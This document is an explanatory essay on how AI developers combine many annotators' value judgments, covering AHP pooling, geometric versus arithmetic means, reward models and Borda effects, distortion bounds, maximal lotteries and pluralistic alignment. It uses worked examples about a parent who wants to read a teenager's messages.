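# Aggregating many annotators' value judgments without averaging away minority views

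## What is combined, and where minority views get lost

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots ask many people how those systems should behave, and combine the answers into a standard for training or testing. The people who give these judgments are called raters, or often "annotators" in machine-learning papers. Raters might pick the better of two replies, rank four replies, or score a proposed rule. They often disagree, and when the question is about values, disagreement does not necessarily mean that anyone has made a mistake. Voting theorists began studying how to turn many judgments into one in the eighteenth century, and decision analysts took up the problem in the twentieth. AI developers now use rules that both groups would recognise.

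Developers collect annotators' judgments partly because nobody can write down in advance everything that makes a reply good, but people can usually recognise the better of two replies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the whole approach to this asymmetry in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The other motive is legitimacy. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) described a growing consensus that developers should not be the only people to decide how language models behave.

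OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from the same premise. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked replies to sensitive prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the written rules for its models. The rankings agreed with the Model Spec about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI worked mainly on the preferences that participants shared, and conceded that for some of the others "no single default will satisfy everyone". Ordinary training also uses paid raters. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers.

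### Comparisons, priorities and averages

The basic unit is the pairwise comparison, a judgment of which of two items is better or more important. In chatbot training, the rater usually just picks one. In Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), a method from decision analysis, the rater also states how many times more important that item is, on a scale from 1 to 9. *On the Measurement of Intangibles* (Saaty, 2013) uses the example of a family buying a house. The family makes 28 pairwise comparisons among eight criteria, and the method turns these into priorities, which are weights that sum to one. Financing has the highest priority, at 0.345.

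A rater who prefers spring to summer twice as much, and summer to winter three times as much, should prefer spring to winter six times as much if their judgments are consistent. Few raters are consistent throughout, so Saaty computes the priorities from the whole table of comparisons at once (they are its principal eigenvector) and advises against proceeding when the table is too inconsistent. Consistency concerns only a rater's own judgments, so a perfectly consistent rater can still disagree with everyone else.

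In a hypothetical example, nine raters compare privacy with safety as aims for an AI assistant that a parent has asked for help reading a teenager's messages. Seven raters consider safety three times as important as privacy, so their priorities are 0.25 for privacy and 0.75 for safety. The other two consider privacy nine times as important as safety, so their priorities are 0.90 for privacy and 0.10 for safety.

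The arithmetic mean, the sum divided by the number of raters, puts privacy at 0.39 and safety at 0.61. The geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* values, puts them at 0.41 and 0.59. Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, illustrate the difference with the numbers 1 and 9. Their arithmetic mean is 5, which is four more than 1 and four less than 9. Their geometric mean is 3, which is three times 1 and a third of 9, so the geometric mean suits judgments about ratios.

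Neither average matches any rater's view. Every rater thinks one aim matters at least three times as much as the other, while both averages give safety about one and a half times the weight of privacy. Nine people who all had that mild preference would produce the same figures, so anyone who sees only the average cannot tell near-agreement from a sharp split. The two dissenters shifted the averages, but safety still ranks first, and the arithmetic mean for privacy is 0.51 from the weight they wanted and 0.14 from the majority's.

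Aggregation can happen at two levels. Judgment-level aggregation, known in the AHP literature as aggregation of individual judgments (AIJ), merges the raters' answers comparison by comparison and then derives one set of priorities from the merged table. Priority-level aggregation (AIP) derives each rater's own priorities and then merges those. *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* (2023) defines each entry in the AIJ table as the product of the raters' entries, each raised to the power of that rater's weight, which is one ninth for nine equal raters. For a single comparison of two items, the geometric mean gives priorities of 0.41 and 0.59 at either level. The results can differ once raters compare several criteria, and then several options under each, because a rater's final priorities depend on all of those comparisons together.

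Two conditions recur in arguments about such rules. The unanimity condition requires that if all raters give the same judgment, the combined judgment matches it. The Pareto principle requires that if every rater ranks A above B, the group ranks A above B. If three raters think A is two, three and five times as good as B, their judgments differ, so the unanimity condition does not apply, but the Pareto principle still requires the group to rank A above B. (Some machine-learning papers, including the survey by Halpern and colleagues, use "unanimity" to mean the Pareto principle.) Both conditions apply only where all raters agree, so neither constrains the result when a panel splits seven to two. A rule that always copied the largest bloc would satisfy both.

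### From a comparison to a trained system

Developers usually train chatbots on raters' judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the standard method as collecting comparisons, fitting a model of the raters' preferences to the pooled judgments, and training the chatbot to score highly on that model.

A language model that has already learned to write produces two or more replies to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. (A ranking of four replies breaks down into six such pairs.) The developer then fits a reward model, a learned function that scores each reply, so that its scores predict the raters' choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

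P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, A has an even chance of winning. If A's score is higher by 1, it wins 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. In the last step, the developer trains the language model to produce replies that score highly, with a penalty for becoming too different from the original model.

As Halpern and colleagues point out, the reward model must generalize from the judged replies to new ones, from the prompts in the data to other prompts, and from the raters who took part to a wider population of users. The formula doesn't record who made which choice. It treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared scale of quality.

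### Where dissent drops out

Some views are missing from the data before anyone combines it. PRISM, a dataset of preferences about AI replies, drew 1,500 participants from 75 countries, but *PLURAL* (2026) criticizes it for lacking diverse values and tilting strongly towards Western countries. *PLURAL* introduces a rival multi-country dataset, so its makers have an interest in finding fault with PRISM, but the number of countries is still a poor measure of the range of values. OpenAI recruited only people who could read English, which it lists as a source of selection bias.

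Developers also filter the raters they have. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes low disagreement with other raters as a common test of a good worker, so dissent can count against a rater. It also describes workers in insecure jobs who, to avoid losing pay, give the answer they think the client wants, so their dissent is never recorded.

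According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent AI projects reduce the votes on each pair of replies to a single majority label and discard the rest as noise. Suppose the nine raters compare a reply that puts safety first with one that puts privacy first, and each picks the reply that fits his or her priorities. The safety reply wins seven to two, but the data then contain only one label in its favour, just as they would if the vote had been nine to nothing.

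*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines this practice in HateXplain, a dataset in which three raters judged each post and often had to decide whether it was hateful or merely offensive. The paper argues that such labels present a value judgment as fact, and its results suggest that models trained on them become overconfident on the posts where confidence is least warranted. The evidence is limited to the boundary between hateful and offensive posts in one dataset, and to one family of models. With three raters per post, a 2–1 split may mean only that a rater misread the post.

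Minority views can also be lost when written criteria are pruned. In *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rate and write criteria for good replies. The full collection averages 15.4 criteria per prompt, many of which conflict. A pruned version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and the researchers say it "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives". For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full set asks for relevant Islamic context, and another asks for no moral or religious commentary unless the user wants it. The pruned set contains neither. Yet the two versions match the crowd's average ranking of replies almost equally well, on 75% and 76% of pairs, so testing them against that average reveals little about what the pruning removed.

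Keeping all nine votes is better, but fitting one score per reply to them still loses a good deal of information. To reproduce a vote of seven to two, the Bradley-Terry model needs a gap of about 1.25 between the two replies' scores (the natural logarithm of 7/2). The calculation ignores that the dissenters care ninefold and the majority threefold, because the raters only picked a reply. The gap would be the same if nine identical people each chose the safety reply seven times out of nine. Halpern and colleagues give an extreme case in which the vote is even, and one comparison per rater cannot distinguish a population that does not care from one that consists of two passionate camps.

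When there are more than two replies, using a single score also favours compromise. With unlimited data, and if each reply's score can be set independently, the fitted scores rank replies by how often raters prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that favours replies few people object to over replies that some people strongly want. A minority may therefore avoid the reply it most dislikes, but it is less likely to get the one it would choose.

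The last loss comes from optimising hard for the score. If training reaches its optimum, the chance of each reply is proportional to its starting chance multiplied by e^(β × score), where β measures how strongly training favours the score over the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the two replies start out equally likely and the raters' judgments stay fixed. At β = 1, the trained model gives the privacy reply 22% of the time, which matches the dissenters' share of the panel. This falls to 7.5% at β = 2 and about 0.19% at β = 5.

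### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment aims for an AI system to reflect the variety of human values rather than one averaged view. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues distinguished three forms of it in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). Wu and Bodhwani keep the same three in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of 70 works, and illustrate them with the question of whether the city should expand car-free streets.

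Overton pluralism means covering the range of reasonable views. It is named after the "Overton window", political scientists' term for the range of acceptable opinion. A model of this kind would present the case for expanding the streets broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and leaving access as it is. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. A view held by two raters in nine presumably qualifies, but one held by two in nine hundred might not. Someone has to decide which views count as reasonable, and a poor decision produces false balance.

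Steerable pluralism means that the model faithfully follows a stated perspective. If a user asks it to put access for people with limited mobility first, it reasons about the streets from that priority. On the panel's question, it would reason from privacy for a user who puts privacy first. The developer must decide which perspectives to allow. Broad labels also invite stereotypes, since people who share a nationality or a religion do not all think alike.

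Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as the population does. If half the residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model gives those answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. On the panel's question it would put privacy first two times in nine. This is useful for simulating a survey. Its drawback for giving advice, which Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that a harmful opinion many people hold will come up often.

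A model can also match a whole population's average while being wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' views still correctly predicts 50% overall, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. A developer who claims to have matched human views therefore has to state whose views they are and at what level the match holds.

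All three forms describe what a system should produce, but not how to combine the judgments behind it when the system needs a single default. There are four main positions on how to do this. Advocates of pooling merge the raters' judgments on each comparison and treat the raters as one decision-maker. Others work out each person's full priorities before combining them, arguing that people with different values remain separate people. A third group gives more weight to better raters, defined as more expert, more consistent or more reliable. A fourth group argues that minorities need a guarantee that no majority can average away, either a minimum level of satisfaction for every group or a share of the outcome that reflects the group's size.

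## The case for pooling judgments

The case for pooling starts from groups that have to give one answer. A jury returns a single verdict, and a chatbot with no information about its user needs a single default reply for a parent who wants help reading a teenager's messages. The argument is that a group that must act as one should also reason from one set of judgments.

Saaty (2012) uses the jury as an example in *Getting Priorities from a Crowd*. Jurors should agree enough to reach a verdict, and he considers a jury a failure if it cannot reach one because it has not understood the case. He also expects disagreement to grow with the size of the group, so a large panel needs a method of combining judgments even when everyone wants to cooperate. Forman and Peniwati write that a group cooperating in this way becomes a new "individual". They mean it as a description of good teamwork when they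 write that "Individual identities are lost with every stage of aggregation."

Pooling produces one table of comparisons, from which the group derives its priorities just as a single rater would. Once the panel has a figure for how much privacy matters relative to safety, it can apply that figure to the next request, such as one about tracking the teenager's phone, and defend both answers with the same reason. If the nine raters had only voted on replies, they would have no such figure to reuse.

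Pooling also reduces error. Suppose all nine raters are trying to estimate the same ratio, and each typically misses it by a factor of two. If their errors are independent, the geometric mean of their judgments typically misses by a factor of 1.26, because averaging nine logarithms cuts the typical error in the logarithm to a third. Pooling doesn't reduce errors that the raters share, such as misreading the question in the same way, and a difference in values is not an error.

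Pooling judgments also has the practical advantage of working with incomplete data. A rater who has compared only one pair of items has no complete set of priorities to combine with anyone else's, but that one comparison can still go into the pooled table. AI developers usually have incomplete data of this kind. Halpern and colleagues note that it covers a sparse set of comparisons from a small share of the people whose views matter.

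### Why the mean must be geometric

Pooling needs a formula that merges nine judgments into one, and the arithmetic mean fails on the panel's only comparison because its result depends on which way the ratio is written. Written as privacy over safety, the judgments are 1/3 from seven raters and 9 from two. Their mean is 2.26, which suggests that privacy matters more than twice as much as safety. Written as safety over privacy, the same judgments are 3 from seven raters and 1/9 from two. Their mean is then 2.36, which suggests that safety matters more than twice as much as privacy.

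The geometric mean is 0.69 for privacy over safety and 1.44 for safety over privacy. The two figures are exact reciprocals, so the wording makes no difference.

In 1983 Saaty and János Aczél, a mathematician who worked on functional equations, proved that no other formula will do. Saaty (1999), in *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, states the theorem in full. It has four conditions:

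- Separability: each judgment makes its own contribution to the result, through the same function for every rater, and a continuous, associative and cancellative operation (such as addition) joins the contributions.
- The unanimity condition: a judgment that every rater shares stays as it is.
- Homogeneity: if every rater's ratio becomes *u* times as large, so does the pooled ratio.
- Reciprocity: swapping the two items in the question turns the pooled ratio into its reciprocal.

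Separability and unanimity leave only formulas that transform each judgment, take an ordinary average and transform back. Homogeneity narrows these to the geometric mean and the power means, which raise every judgment to some power, average the results and take the corresponding root. The arithmetic mean is the power mean with exponent 1. Reciprocity then rules out all the power means, because a power mean passes that test only if it gives the same answer with its exponent and with the negative of its exponent. This never happens when raters disagree. On the panel, exponent 1 gives 2.26 for privacy over safety and exponent −1 gives 0.42. (If raters carry unequal weights, the same reasoning leads to a weighted geometric mean.)

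Reciprocity matters so much because the group is treated as one person. Someone who considers safety three times as important as privacy must consider privacy a third as important as safety, and Forman and Peniwati require the same of a group that behaves like an individual. The geometric mean also preserves consistency, so if every rater is perfectly consistent, the pooled table is too.

Pooled ratios also reflect how strongly people feel. The two dissenters gave a ratio of nine and the majority gave three. Nine is three squared, so on a multiplicative scale each dissenter moves the pooled ratio twice as far as each member of the majority. If one of the seven adopted the dissenters' judgment, the six remaining raters would balance the three dissenters and the pooled ratio would be 1. If another did the same, privacy would come first with four supporters out of nine, which could not happen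 under a head count.

Saaty offers an answer to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that with more than two options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can always meet four modest conditions: the rule produces an order, it ranks one option above another whenever everyone does (the Pareto principle), it ignores irrelevant options, and no one person dictates the result. Saaty argues that a rule can meet these conditions if people state their preferences as ratios, because ratios show the strength of a preference as well as the order. But this assumes that one person's "nine times" means the same as another's, and it lets raters gain influence by exaggerating, up to the top of the scale. Pooling can also violate the Pareto principle when a decision involves several criteria.

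### Which groups should pool

The theorem does not establish that nine strangers are the right kind of group. Forman and Peniwati argue that context matters more than mechanics, and that the choice of method depends on whether a group acts as a unit or as separate individuals. In their view, people should pool their judgments if they are willing or required to set aside their own preferences for the good of an organisation. Those who act in their own right, with different value systems, should each work out their own priorities and then combine them. They consider the Pareto principle irrelevant to a group that pools, because there are no individual priorities left for the result to respect.

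Saaty at first used a different rule. In 1994, by their account, he recommended combining the final priorities of experts and pooling the judgments of novices. His 2012 essay is closer to their rule. It recommends pooling judgments when people cooperate and combining final priorities when they do not wish to work together. He suggests sorting people with different backgrounds into clusters and combining the clusters' final results, weighted by each cluster's knowledge or size.

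For many AI raters the two tests conflict. Crowd workers who judge replies about politics or family life are mostly novices, so Saaty's earlier advice favours pooling. They have also never met and hold different values, so Forman and Peniwati's rule favours keeping their priorities separate. Saaty's advice makes sense if the problem is inexperience, because pooling early lets mistakes cancel before they spread through a long calculation. It doesn't help when raters understand the question but disagree about the answer. Peniwati (1999), in *An Unifying Theory for Social Choice and Synergitic Group Decision Making*, calls aggregation in a population at large "fundamentally different" from aggregation in a team, and a panel that represents a chatbot's users looks much more like a population.

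Even a real team may be too divided for its average to mean much. Saaty and Vargas propose a test for this in *Dispersion of Group Judgments*. They divide each judgment by the group's geometric mean, invert any ratio below 1, and take the geometric mean of the resulting ratios. This dispersion is 1 when everyone agrees and rises with disagreement. They accept the group's mean as representative only if a group answering at random would have less than a 5% chance of a dispersion that low. One group of six in their paper passes with a dispersion of 1.91, compared with an average of 2.38 for random groups of that size.

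The panel fails because its dispersion is 3.12, higher than the average of 2.52 that Saaty and Vargas's formula gives for nine people answering at random. The seven agree perfectly with one another, and so do the two, so all of the dispersion comes from the distance between the two camps. Saaty and Vargas would not accept 0.69 as this group's judgment. They would have the raters discuss the comparison further or divide them into subgroups.

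### One reward model for everyone

Standard RLHF has no such test. The developer fits one reward model to all the annotators' comparisons. This aggregates individual judgments, with each judgment recorded as a simple choice instead of a ratio.

Discarding the ratios loses much of the information about how strongly annotators hold their views. If the two dissenters considered privacy only twice as important as safety, instead of nine times, the pooled AHP ratio would fall from 0.69 to 0.50, but the gap between the two replies' fitted scores would still be ln(3.5), or about 1.25.

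Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the fitted scores rank replies by the Borda count. Take one prompt, and suppose the developer draws pairs of replies at random and knows what share of raters prefers each reply to each other one. Write r(A) for the score of reply A and σ for the Bradley-Terry curve, so that the model's predicted chance of A beating B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). The fit picks the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. At those scores, a small change to any one of them brings no improvement, so the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For reply A, this condition becomes:

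average over B of P(A beats B) = average over B of σ(r(A) − r(B))

The left side is A's actual win rate against a randomly drawn rival, which is its Borda score. The right side is the win rate that the model predicts for A. If a reply against itself counts as a tie, this predicted rate is the same increasing function of the fitted score for every reply, so a reply with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score. Ernst Zermelo published the equation in a 1929 paper on tournament results, and several mathematicians have rediscovered it since. In the proof, each reply's score can vary independently. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so it may rank replies differently from their Borda scores.

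Developers who first reduce each pair's votes to a majority label end up using a different rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by the fraction of their head-to-head contests that they win by a majority. The share of raters preferring A to B becomes 1 or 0, so A's average win rate equals that fraction.

The difference can matter a lot to a minority. Suppose nine raters rank three replies to the parent: help to read the messages, suggest talking to the teenager first, or refuse. Five rank them in that order. The other four rank talking first, refusing second and helping last.

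| Reply | Votes against each rival | Borda score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to read | 5 of 9 against talking, 5 of 9 against refusing | 56% | 2 |
| Suggest talking | 4 of 9 against reading, 9 of 9 against refusing | 72% | 1 |
| Refuse | 4 of 9 against reading, 0 of 9 against talking | 22% | 0 |

A reward model fitted to all the votes ranks "talking" highest, a reply that every rater puts first or second. A model fitted to majority labels ranks "reading" highest, though four of the nine raters put it last. Majority labels also exaggerate the winner's lead. With one label per pair, the best-fitting gap between two replies' scores is infinite, compared with 1.25 when all the votes are used. The gap in the trained model stays finite only because of the limits of the training procedure.

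However, Borda does not reliably protect minorities, because its result depends on which replies the developer happened to sample. Without the refusal, which is nobody's first choice, reading would beat talking by five votes to four. Reading would also win if the sample contained eight near-identical versions of the talking reply, since each version would mostly be compared with its own copies and beat them only half the time. Language models readily produce such near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies that resemble many others, but somebody then has to decide which replies count as similar.

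### What pooled choices can cost

RLHF has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much it can lose when raters disagree. They assume that each user gets some utility between 0 and 1 from each reply, and they judge a trained system by its average utility across users. The system's policy is the set of probabilities with which it gives each reply. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible policy's average utility to that of the policy the method produces. The best possible distortion is 1. A distortion of 3 means that, for some populations, the method delivers only about a third of the achievable utility.

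In this model, each person chooses between two replies with a probability of σ(η × the difference in utility). The parameter η measures how reliably people pick the reply they prefer, and is unrelated to β, the strength of optimisation in training.

Some distortion is unavoidable if each rater contributes a single comparison, and the proof relies on a minority with intense preferences. Suppose η = 5 and 20% of users get a utility of 1 from one special reply and nothing from any other. The remaining 80% get 0.1 from every ordinary reply and nothing from the special one. When the special reply is compared with an ordinary one, the minority almost always votes for it. The majority votes against it only 62% of the time because its preference is weak, so the overall vote is even. Votes between two ordinary replies are also even, since nobody prefers either. No amount of this data could therefore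 identify the special reply, even though its average utility is 0.20 and every other reply's is 0.08.

The loss comes from the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. A utility gap of 1 is ten times as large as a gap of 0.1, but it moves a person's vote only four times as far from even odds (49 percentage points against 12). Counting votes therefore understates strong preferences. If the majority's utility shrinks towards zero and the number of replies grows, the unavoidable distortion approaches:

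(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

This is about 2.5 when η = 5, and close to η/2 for larger values.

RLHF can do worse. Gölz and colleagues show that if nothing restricts how far training may move the model from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of that expression, or about 6.4 when η = 5. For large η it is at least about η, twice the unavoidable minimum. With a limit on how far the model may move, the distortion can grow exponentially with η, and for some ways of choosing the pairs that raters see, it has no upper bound. The results for unrestricted training also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by a Bradley-Terry fit to users' choices. Its top model could be about η times less useful to the average user than another model on the list.

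Pooling judgments can also favor a minority over the majority. In the example behind the exponential result, most users love reply C, like A slightly and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority likes only B. Raters nearly always see A or B next to C, and both usually lose, but the minority's votes make B lose slightly less often, so B gets a higher score than A. If the starting model almost never produces C, and the limit on training keeps it that way, the trained model gives B nearly all the time, although hardly anyone wants it.

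Collecting a little more information from each rater would help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the types of voter in a population and their proportions. To use the comparisons this way, developers must record which ones came from the same person, but the standard reward model discards that information. The time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

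### Maximal lotteries

When developers have only one anonymous choice per rater, the best method for average welfare is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. A lottery gives each reply a probability of being chosen. One lottery beats another if, on average, raters prefer a reply drawn from the first to a reply drawn from the second. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats.

If one reply beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always gives that reply. When the majorities form a cycle, it chooses among the replies at random. Suppose three raters rank the replies to the parent, from best to worst, as reading, talking, refusing; another three as talking, refusing, reading; and the last three as refusing, reading, talking. Reading then beats talking, talking beats refusing, and refusing beats reading, each by six to three. The maximal lottery gives each reply a third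 of the time.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies the same idea to language models. The developer trains the model against opponents generated from its own earlier versions, aiming for a policy that no rival policy beats. Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF achieves the lowest distortion possible with one comparison per rater, whatever the starting model and however far training may move it. Since no rival beats the NLHF policy on average, it wins at least half its contests against the policy with the highest average utility. The Bradley-Terry curve is steepest at even odds and flattens further out, which limits how high a win rate can be for given utilities:

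win rate − 1/2 ≤ η × (L × NLHF policy's utility − ℓ × best policy's utility)

Here L is 1/4, the slope of σ at zero, and ℓ is the average slope of σ between zero and η. The left side is at least zero, so the best policy's utility is at most L/ℓ times that of the NLHF policy. This ratio equals the minimum distortion given above.

That guarantee concerns average utility, but utility may be distributed very unevenly. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reply worth 2 to everyone has the same average as a reply worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. With only two replies, the maximal lottery follows the majority. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two replies that are almost tied. Without a limit on training, both RLHF and NLHF always give the slightly more popular reply, and a tiny shift in opinion reverses the outcome. On the original panel, the seven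 raters who put safety first would always get their reply and the two dissenters would never get theirs. When five raters favour reading the messages and four favour talking first, the maximal lottery always chooses reading, even though the Borda count would choose the compromise.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured how aggregation can affect particular groups. They used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities, simulated one comparison per person, and compared six overlapping groups, including groups defined by age, gender and coffee expertise. For each group, they divided the welfare it would get from its best fixed lottery over the coffees by the welfare it actually received, so a higher ratio is worse. The worst group's ratio averaged 1.28 under NLHF, compared with 1.12 when the four coffees were served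 at random. NLHF raised welfare for the population as a whole but lowered it for several of the groups.

Coffee is a mild test of disagreement, and the researchers chose the groups partly by judgment. In their second study, an AI system playing 16 personas rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. NLHF's worst-group figure was 1.36. Choosing at random did much worse, at 1.74, partly because two of the explanations were false.

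Brodkey and colleagues used a method that learns a separate lottery for each group and blends the lotteries of all the groups a user belongs to. This reduced the worst-group figure to 1.08 for coffee and 1.07 for the explanations. The method requires each user's group memberships both in training and in use, so a chatbot that has only the parent's question could not use it to choose a reply.

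## The case for combining each person's finished priorities

Priority-level aggregation derives each person's priorities first and then combines them. The argument for this order is that a person's judgments depend on each other, so one answer can be misleading when separated from the rest.

Suppose two raters compare two replies to the parent, one suggesting a talk with the teenager and the other refusing to help. The first rater considers privacy nine times as important as safety, which gives the aims weights of 0.9 and 0.1. She thinks the talk serves privacy four times as well as the refusal, which might lead the parent to buy spyware, so the replies' shares under privacy are 0.8 and 0.2. She thinks the refusal serves safety four times as well as the talk. The second rater considers safety nine times as important as privacy. He thinks the talk serves safety four times as well as the refusal,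 and the refusal serves privacy four times as well as the talk. A rater's overall priority for a reply is the weight of each aim times the reply's share under that aim, added across the two aims. For the talk, this is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for both raters, so both prefer it by almost three to one.

Pooling the two raters' answers hides the fact that both prefer the talk. Their answers to every question are reciprocals, so every geometric mean is 1 and the pooled priorities are 0.5 for each reply. If the raters swap their opinions about the replies but keep their weights for privacy and safety, both prefer the refusal, again by 0.74 to 0.26. The pooled table stays the same because the same answers go into it. Combining their finished priorities gives the talk 0.74 in the first case and 0.26 in the second.

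The two methods give different results because the raters have different values. If both raters had given privacy and safety the same weights, both methods would have produced 0.5. This supports Forman and Peniwati's rule that people with different value systems should work out their own priorities before those priorities are combined. Pooling individual judgments loses the context of each person's values, which also explains Ramanathan and Ganesh's objection that pooling can overrule a preference everyone shares.

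### From one rater's table to a group result

Suppose one of the two dissenters on the original panel also considers a third aim, the parent's authority. Each entry in her table shows how many times more important the aim in the row is than the aim in the column.

| | Privacy | Authority | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Authority | 1/3 | 1 | 4 |
| Safety | 1/9 | 1/4 | 1 |

*My part is bigger than yours* (Kułakowski and Szybowski, 2024), a paper on dividing credit among co-authors, describes two common ways to turn such a table into priorities. The simpler one takes the geometric mean of each row, which here gives 3.00, 1.10 and 0.30, and divides each mean by their sum. The dissenter's priorities are then 0.68 for privacy, 0.25 for authority and 0.07 for safety. Her answers are slightly inconsistent, because she rates authority four times as important as safety but her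 other two answers imply three times. The priorities from this method put that ratio at 3.6.

The other way is Saaty's eigenvector method, which finds priorities such that each aim's priority is proportional to a weighted sum of the ratios in its row. Each ratio's weight is the priority of the aim in its column. The two methods always agree for three aims but can differ slightly for four or more if the rater is inconsistent.

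The last step combines the raters' lists, using either an arithmetic or a geometric mean. On the original panel, with only privacy and safety to compare, the arithmetic mean gives 0.39 for privacy, as before. The geometric means are 0.33 for privacy and 0.48 for safety, which sum to 0.81. Dividing each by that total, so that they sum to 1, gives 0.41 and 0.59, exactly what pooling gave.

The results match because the priorities come from row geometric means, and Kułakowski and Szybowski note that the two levels are equivalent in that case. Both procedures multiply the same answers together and take the same roots, and the order doesn't affect the result. The levels can give different results if the analyst uses the eigenvector on larger inconsistent tables, takes an arithmetic mean of the priorities, or adds up scores across several aims, as in the example of the talk and the refusal.

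So on this panel, working out each person's priorities first doesn't help the dissenters, because the last step still averages seven people at 0.25 and two at 0.90 into a single figure near 0.4. But before that step, someone can look at the nine lists, notice the split and decide not to average them.

### Arithmetic and geometric averages

Finished priorities always sum to one, so their arithmetic mean across people doesn't depend on which way the question is worded, whereas the arithmetic mean of pooled ratios does. Forman and Peniwati accept either the arithmetic or the geometric mean for combining finished priorities. They prefer the geometric mean for anyone who wants the result to keep its meaning as a ratio, and note that the arithmetic mean is simpler and more familiar.

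Priorities have the same form as probabilities, since both are non-negative numbers that sum to one. The choice of average therefore has an exact counterpart in opinion pooling, the study of how to merge several people's probabilities for the same events. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2016) reviews linear pooling, which uses the arithmetic average, and geometric pooling, which uses the geometric average. Geometric pooling is also called logarithmic pooling because it amounts to averaging logarithms.

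The two methods differ most in how they handle extreme views. Suppose the scale had no upper limit and the two dissenters considered privacy 99 times as important as safety, instead of nine. Their priority for privacy would rise from 0.90 to 0.99. The linear result would barely move, from 0.39 to 0.41, but the geometric result would jump from 0.41 to 0.54 and put privacy first. Linear pooling limits any one person's influence because nobody can give an aim more than 1 or less than 0, while geometric pooling has no such limit.

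Geometric averaging lets one rater veto a value by giving it a priority of exactly zero. If one dissenter gives safety zero, the product for safety is zero, and so is the group's priority, whatever the other eight raters think. Linear pooling would still give safety 0.59. If a second rater gives privacy zero, both products are zero and the method has no result. AHP tables cannot produce a zero because every ratio in them is finite, but a rater can come close. If one dissenter considered safety a millionth as important as privacy and the other raters' priorities stayed the same, the group's priority for privacy under geometric averaging would be 0.72. This veto power can protect a minority from something it finds intolerable, but raters can also gain it by exaggerating their views.

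Each rule also has a formal advantage over the other. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) reports that linear pooling is the only standard rule that keeps any probability that all members share and makes the group's probability for an event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. But its result can depend on whether people learn something before or after they combine their views.

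For priorities, the equivalent of learning something is that an option drops out. Von Solms (2009), in *Homogeneity and Choice Aggregation in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, describes two judges with exactly opposite views of three criteria. The first considers A three times as important as B, and B twice as important as C. The second reverses every ratio. Their priorities, and the two averages, are:

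| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Second judge | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Linear average | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Geometric average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The linear average ranks A above C, even though the first judge prefers A to C by a factor of six and the second prefers C to A by the same factor. This happens because the second judge gave more weight to B, which left less for A and C. If B is removed before averaging and each judge's remaining priorities are rescaled to sum to one, the linear average of A and C is a tie. If B is removed after averaging, A leads by 0.52 to 0.48. The geometric average is a tie in either order.

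This favours the geometric average for a developer whose list of candidate principles keeps changing. The linear average is safer if the developer worries more about a few raters exaggerating.

### Comparing one person's priorities with another's

Both averages assume that one person's numbers mean the same as another's. Comparisons alone cannot show this, because they measure only how important a person's concerns are relative to each other. A rater who cares deeply about the parent's question and one who hardly cares can both say that privacy is nine times as important as safety, which gives each of them priorities of 0.90 for privacy and 0.10 for safety.

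Making everyone's priorities sum to one gives each person the same total to distribute. This resembles one person, one vote as a principle of fairness, and there is a good case for it. But it doesn't measure how much each person has at stake. If the two dissenters had twice as much at stake, and their priorities summed to two to reflect that, the arithmetic result for privacy would rise from 0.39 to 0.49.

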